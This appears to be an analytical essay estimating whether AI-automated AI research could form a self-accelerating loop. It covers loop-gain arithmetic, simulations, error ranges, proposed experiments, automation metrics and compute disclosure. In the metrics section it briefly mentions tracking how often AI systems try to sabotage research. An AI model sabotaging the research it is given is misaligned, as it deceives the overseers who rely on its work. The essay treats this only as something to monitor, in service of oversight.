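Suppose AI can find 40% of the possible improvements and people haven't found any yet. A search with a = 3 finds 38% of all the improvements, and doubling the search to a = 6 finds only another 2%. After that, people find the same proportion of the remaining improvements per unit of effort as they did before the AI model was introduced. A new AI model therefore produces a jump in progress, but not a lasting acceleration. Better models can find improvements that earlier ones couldn't, which produces further jumps. These may look like a smooth trend if companies release models often.

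Cunningham and Shetty give examples from early 2026. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for about two days on training a small language model. It tried roughly 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together cut the time to reach GPT-2's performance by about 11%. In the NanoGPT competition, two AI contributions saved around 1% each, while Muon, a training method that people invented, saved 21%. Newer models can probably find larger improvements, though METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that the most important parts of training are still largely beyond them.

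In a second version of the model, the robot eats the apples and grows one centimetre for every two it eats. If each extra centimetre of reach gives it three new apples, growing by one centimetre lets it grow by another 1.5, so the gain is 1.5. If each extra centimetre gives it only one apple, the gain is 0.5. The gain therefore depends on how many undiscovered improvements are just beyond AI's present reach. It could fall below one where apples are sparse and rise again higher up the tree.

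The model leaves out AI's help to human researchers and the limits on experiment compute. It also assumes that human discoveries don't open up new improvements for AI to find, though Cunningham and Shetty expect that they do.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

AI progress could accelerate only in the skills that improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish these narrow capabilities from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the loop to continue.

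Suppose each doubling of algorithmic efficiency raises efficiency's growth rate by 10% but adds 20% less broad capability than the previous doubling did. After each doubling, broad capability grows at 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88 times its previous rate, so AI's usefulness outside AI research grows more slowly even as algorithmic progress accelerates. This could happen if ordinary work depends on data that better algorithms can't replace.

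AI has improved especially fast at tasks whose results are easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes AI systems completing very large software projects with only moderately sophisticated supporting software.

AI's research judgement is getting better too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Mythos Preview's decisions about what to do next in AI research beat people's 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. Lifland and colleagues mention preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts' research taste. But those results come from verifiable tasks, so they are weaker evidence of how well AI chooses a research direction when nobody can check the answer for months.

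A narrow acceleration might end if the remaining improvements need abilities that it hasn't improved. It could also spread to other abilities. For example, an AI good only at optimising benchmarks might discover an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything. Until the acceleration spreads, slow progress in broad capabilities would hold back revenue, and therefore also the slower loop in which revenue pays for chips.

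### How far software can improve

Any method of making software more efficient eventually reaches a limit. In one version of Burtsev's model, research gets harder in inverse proportion to the distance left. If the boost from better AI stays constant, the gain falls in a straight line, from its starting value G₀ to zero at the limit. It drops below one after a fraction

1 − 1/G₀

of the distance. A loop that starts with a gain of 2 accelerates for half of the way, and one that starts at 1.2 accelerates for only a sixth. Burtsev notes that a major scientific advance could move the limit further away, which would give the loop more room.

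Forethought uses the same straight-line decline to simulate what happens after AI has taken over all AI research and the stock of chips stays fixed. Three parameters drive the results:

| Parameter | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speedup of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Loop gain at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in factors of ten | 6 | 11 | 16 |

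A fourth parameter, the benefit of adding researchers who work in parallel, affects how quickly progress speeds up or slows down, but not which of the two happens.

Forethought based its estimate of the initial speedup partly on a survey of five AI researchers, whose answers implied that software progress would become 10 to 28 times as fast, depending on how the question was asked. It chose a lower median because weaker AI systems would already have found many of the easy improvements.

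To estimate the distance to the limits, Forethought assumes that training the first fully automated researcher takes 10^28 operations, compared with about 10^24 for a human lifetime of learning. Matching human efficiency would therefore improve training efficiency by about four orders of magnitude (range two to six). Forethought adds another four to ten orders of magnitude for ways to learn better than people do, such as studying for the equivalent of thousands of years or using only well-chosen material.

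The simulations draw values at random from these ranges:

| Progress at the recent pace | Chance of fitting it into one year | Chance of fitting it into four months |
|---|---|---|
| More than 3 years | About 60% | About 40% |
| More than 10 years | About 20% | About 10% |

Three years of progress corresponds to a thousandfold increase in effective compute, which here comes entirely from software. Growth in the number of chips would add to it.

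These odds do not measure the chance of a self-sustaining acceleration. Forethought assumes that software supplied half of recent progress, so fitting three years of progress into one requires software to improve at six times its old pace, and fitting ten years into one requires 20 times. Its range for the initial speedup gives a 60% chance of a value above 6 and a 17% chance of one above 20. These probabilities are almost the same as the simulated results, which suggests that the runs that accelerate and the runs that slow down roughly cancel out, so most of the forecast could be right even if the gain were always one.

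Forethought also tried a version of its model in which AI speeds up research gradually before full automation. The chance of more than ten years of progress in one year rose to 32%, but probably because that version also assumes a higher initial gain and more room for improvement.

### Would the explosion be short?

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect much less progress from software alone, because they think a shortage of experiment compute would soon stop the acceleration. Forethought sets the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute at one, while Erdil and Barnett use the manufacturing estimate of about 0.7 and conclude that the acceleration would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. With this lower elasticity, Forethought's other median values, and equal weights on labour and compute,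 the gain would fall below one once AI labour had grown 2.2-fold.

Erdil and Barnett also argue that decades of better programming tools have made research easier without dramatically accelerating it. METR's finding that the pace of Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled weakens this point. Erdil and Barnett admit that the evidence is poor and that AI research could be unusual enough for the elasticity to be one or higher. They still consider an explosion driven only by software unlikely, and expect AI to speed up progress mainly by automating ordinary work across the economy, including chipmaking.

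Critics of Forethought's simulations object that the mathematics makes guesses look like measurements. For example, Forethought's estimate of how far software can improve includes a fundamental improvement on the brain's learning algorithm, which it puts at "Maybe 3-30X", but it gives no strong reason why the figure could not be 300 or three million. Forethought calls the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and puts little faith in the exact numbers. The guess about limits mostly affects the chance of extreme outcomes. Raising the upper end of the gains beyond human learning from 10 orders of magnitude to 16 adds about ten percentage points to the chance of ten years of progress in one year, but hardly changes the chance of three years of progress in one year.

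## How wide the error is and which data would narrow it

The loop gain estimate of 0.56 is the product of three uncertain factors whose errors multiply, so the true value may not be safely below the threshold.

### How the errors combine

As an illustration, suppose the 90% range is a factor of 2 either way for the returns to research effort, 2.5 for the response of effort to capability, and 1.3 for the response of capability to efficiency. If all three estimates were too low by these amounts, the gain would be 2 × 2.5 × 1.3 = 6.5 times too low. Independent errors partly cancel, however. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, and independent errors then combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

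√((ln 2)² + (ln 2.5)² + (ln 1.3)²) = 1.18

The error is a factor of e^1.18, or about 3.25, in either direction, so the gain has a 90% range of 0.17 to 1.8. If the errors in the logarithms follow a bell curve, the gain has about a one in five chance of being above one.

Squaring gives the largest error most of the weight. The response of effort to capability accounts for 60% of the sum under the square root, the returns to research effort for 35%, and the response of capability to efficiency for only 5%. Removing the error from one factor at a time gives these ranges:

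| Factor without error | 90% range for the gain | Chance of a gain above one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17 to 1.8 | 21% |
| Response of capability to efficiency | 0.18 to 1.8 | 20% |
| Returns to research effort | 0.22 to 1.5 | 16% |
| Response of effort to capability | 0.27 to 1.2 | 10% |

The one-in-five chance depends on the central value, so it is not a forecast. With the same errors, the chance is 45% if the central value is 0.92 (the gain when efficiency grows sixfold a year) and 2% if it is 0.23 (the gain with a lower uplift and a limited role for labour).

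Small errors matter most when the gain is near the threshold of 1. If the gain is 0.5, an error of 10% either way puts the long-run multiplier between 1.8 and 2.2. If it is 0.95, the same error puts the multiplier anywhere from 7 to infinity, although the next year or two would look much the same at either end of that range.

### What this calculation leaves out

The errors are not fully independent. Ho and colleagues use one statistical framework both to score capabilities and to estimate efficiency growth, so the same data can enter the product twice. Suppose the best models gain 14 index points a year while training compute quadruples. If each factor of e in compute adds 6.5 points, compute accounts for 9 of the 14 points and algorithms for the other 5. If research effort also triples each year and each point adds 9% to effort, the gain is about 0.4. Now suppose the true response to compute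 is 30% higher. A calculation that treats the errors as independent would raise the gain by 30%. But compute then accounts for almost 12 points and algorithms for only about 2, so the gain falls to about 0.2.

Other shared errors don't affect the loop gain estimate. For example, if the index exaggerates every gap between models by a fifth, we overestimate how much capability responds to efficiency and underestimate how much effort responds to capability, and the two errors cancel.

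The formula itself may also be wrong. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four measures of capability and found evidence of one in three. Across those three, two straight lines fitted best, a steeper one for reasoning models and a shallower one for the rest, which suggests a single change of pace. But for any one of the three, several upward-bending curves also fitted well, which would suggest that progress is still speeding up. More precise scores for the same models might not show which pattern is right.

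The factors also change while researchers measure them. METR began its second trial in August 2025 and reported results in February 2026, and OpenAI's use of coding agents can grow 100-fold in that time. So a six-month study estimates an average over a period that has already ended.

Labour and compute also tend to rise together, which is a problem for all the methods. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to buy them proportionally more compute. He calculates that allowing for this cuts AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration from METR's 80% to less than half. METR was confident that training compute had not caused the acceleration, but Tadepalli's argument is about all R&D compute, including compute for experiments. The loop gain holds compute constant, so chips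 that a company buys because its researchers have become more productive belong to the slower loop through spending.

### The most valuable missing data

The table ranks four kinds of data by how much they might narrow the range. The reductions in error are guesses, and the central value stays at 0.56.

| New data | Assumed reduction in error | 90% range for the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI agents in research | Response of effort, from 2.5 to 1.4 | 0.25 to 1.3 |
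| Efficiency at several scales | Returns, from 2 to 1.4; response of capability, from 1.3 to 1.15 | 0.21 to 1.5 |
| Training compute since 2024 | Returns, from 2 to 1.6 | 0.19 to 1.6 |
| Share of advances made by AI | Response of effort, from 2.5 to 2.3 | 0.18 to 1.7 |

Spending on agents is the first thing to measure because it bears on the least certain factor, AI labour's share of spending. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on that share, whereas the value of capability relative to quantity in their spending method is uncertain by only a factor of 1.4 either way. Spending figures would also improve the estimate of returns, but they would be misleading if the company was using far too few or far too many agents.

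To measure efficiency at several scales, a company would compare its old and new algorithms at last year's compute, as Davidson proposes, and repeat the comparison at other levels of compute. Some runs should also hold the training data fixed, to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better data.

Training compute is the simplest item to publish, since it is one number per model. Outsiders can follow total spending. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You tracks the company's spending from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of almost $40 billion. That total does not show how much compute went into each model. Cunningham and colleagues also want figures for post-training.

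The share of technical advances that AI produces would measure its contribution more directly, but it is hard to define. A simple count would treat a 1% saving and a new training method as equal. Test results are also mixed, with Cunningham and colleagues reporting that models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem but often fail at complex debugging. Even a well-measured share would give only AI's total contribution, so estimating the loop gain would require measuring how the share changes from one model to the next.

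### Experiments a company could run

To measure how effort responds to capability, a company could give a random half of its researchers a new model and leave the others with the old one. The closer the models are in capability, the larger the trial must be. A trial as precise as METR's second one would be enough for models five index points apart. For models one point apart, the error would have to be about a quarter as large, which requires about 16 times as many tasks.

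The main drawback of the trial is that researchers using the worse model get less done. If each point raises a researcher's output by 9%, researchers whose model is five points behind produce about 35% less. In a two-week trial with 100 researchers, half of them using the worse model, the company would lose about 35 researcher-weeks of work.

The two groups could also affect each other. Researchers with the better model would submit more experiments and lengthen the queue for chips, which would slow the other group and exaggerate the model's benefit. If they shared their code, the other group would speed up and the benefit would look too small. Assigning whole teams to each group, each team with its own chips, would reduce both problems but leave fewer units to compare.

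A second experiment would give teams random amounts of labour and compute to measure how easily one replaces the other (the elasticity of substitution). Cunningham and colleagues warn that this is expensive. Small changes in the inputs would reveal little, because the results would be similar whether the elasticity is high or low. With equal weights on the two inputs, doubling labour alone multiplies research speed by 1.41 if the elasticity is 1 and by 1.33 if it is 0.5. Ten times the labour multiplies it by 3.2 and 1.8, which are much easier to tell apart.

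A company won't hire ten times as many researchers for a trial, but it could give some teams ten times as many AI agents, which Cunningham and colleagues suggest as a cheaper substitute for human labour. The result would apply to people only if a shortage of chips limits agents and people in the same way. Luck could also distort the result, because one team's big discovery could outweigh the effect of every other team's budget.

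Universities could run such trials on small models, but these trials might miss the most important discoveries. A University of Chicago team, writing for Epoch AI, reviewed past advances and ran some small tests. It found that researchers had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate the biggest advances.

The easiest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. Suppose a manager answers 1.3 times as much with twice the researchers and 1.4 times as much with twice the compute. If the elasticity of substitution is 1, the answer for both should be 1.3 × 1.4 = 1.82. A higher answer suggests that researchers and compute are complements, and a lower answer suggests that they are substitutes.

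Such a survey takes an afternoon, but few managers could answer precisely enough, because with equal weights and constant returns, an elasticity of 0.5 makes the answer for both inputs together only about 12% higher than the product of the answers for each alone. Managers also have a reason to exaggerate what a larger budget would achieve. METR criticised Anthropic's staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and a survey of managers could easily have the same faults.

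### Metrics for tracking automation

Routine records could fill some of the gaps without an experiment. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics for AI companies, governments and outside researchers. Several concern oversight, such as how often AI systems try to sabotage research and which actions they can take without human approval. Six are directly useful for estimating the loop gain:

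| Metric | Feasibility | Commercial sensitivity | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly fall in compute needed for a given score | Moderate to high | Low to moderate | Mixes algorithms, data and scale |
| Staff views on productivity | High | Low | Subjective |
| How researchers spend their time | Moderate | Low to moderate | Time is not output |
| Number of researchers and their performance | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Hiring can rise as automation spreads |
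| How compute is divided between uses | Moderate to high | High | Companies may define uses differently |
| Compute's share of R&D spending | High | Moderate | Also rises with larger training runs |

The most valuable missing number is AI labour's share of R&D spending. We could calculate it from two of these metrics by multiplying compute's share of R&D spending by the share of that compute used by research agents. Records of researchers' time would help with Kwa's estimate of uplift from code output.

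Chan and colleagues warn that many of the metrics lag behind events, and that automation and progress may not rise together. If a single human task still limits progress, automating it could speed progress up dramatically but barely change the metrics. A company could therefore cross the threshold with little change in its automation figures beforehand.

### Why companies hold the data back

The figures that would help most are also useful to competitors. Chan and colleagues rate a company's division of compute as highly sensitive because it reveals both the company's resources and how productively it uses them. Anthropic gave a similar reason for its redactions to METR's report. Many companies stopped disclosing pretraining compute in 2024, although the EU's AI Act requires some disclosure. Companies might also understate automation for fear of government intervention, although good results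 are useful advertising.

Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report sensitive figures to governments in confidence, perhaps for publication as industry totals. Totals would protect each company's secrets, but they could hide a company whose gain was above 1 if the other companies' gains were not.

Some companies have started to publish more. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents and how it allocates compute. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company. It would have to repeat these measurements across several releases to show how effort responds to a better model. Disclosure by one company may also encourage others to disclose. Kaplan wrote that he was "responding in kind" when he published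 Anthropic's loss curve twelve days after OpenAI published its own.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how companies could report compute use in a form that outsiders can check. A company would log every job on its chips, convert different chips to a common unit, and use AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs by purpose. It would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them. Dean and Larsen designed the scheme to verify a slowdown, where companies might have strong reasons to cheat, and think extra safeguards could keep the error to about 6%.

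Estimating the loop gain needs much less precision, since the largest error is now a factor of 2.5, but it does need finer categories. Dean and Larsen's sample disclosure puts all capabilities research under one heading, with 64% of compute. Their definition of internal inference combines coding agents, evaluations, and the practice attempts models make during reinforcement learning, but only the agents that do research count as AI labour.

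### Results that would point above or below one

The cleanest test would hold a company's staff and chips constant and see whether the growth rate of efficiency kept rising. No leading company is likely to agree to that, so researchers will probably have to combine separate measurements. Here are two made-up sets of results:

| Measurement | Gain above one | Gain below one |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly efficiency growth at constant training compute | 6 times | 2 times |
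| Yearly growth of research effort | 3 times | 3 times |
| Extra research effort per index point | 12% | 6% |
| Index points per factor of e in efficiency | 6 | 5 |
| Loop gain | 1.2 | 0.2 |

One set of results would not be enough, because research effort can jump for a while after a company first adopts agents, even if later models add little. Evidence for a gain above one would be stronger if two or three successive models each raised effort by at least as much per point as the one before, and if efficiency growth kept rising by more than new staff and chips could explain. The gain would more likely be below one if the effect per point shrank, or if efficiency growth levelled off while spending on agents kept climbing.

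The two kinds of evidence could also conflict, for example if progress kept speeding up for years at a company whose measured factors multiply to 0.5. Researchers should then check whether the extra speed comes from chips bought with growing revenue or from other companies' ideas, since a measurement of one company's software loop includes neither.
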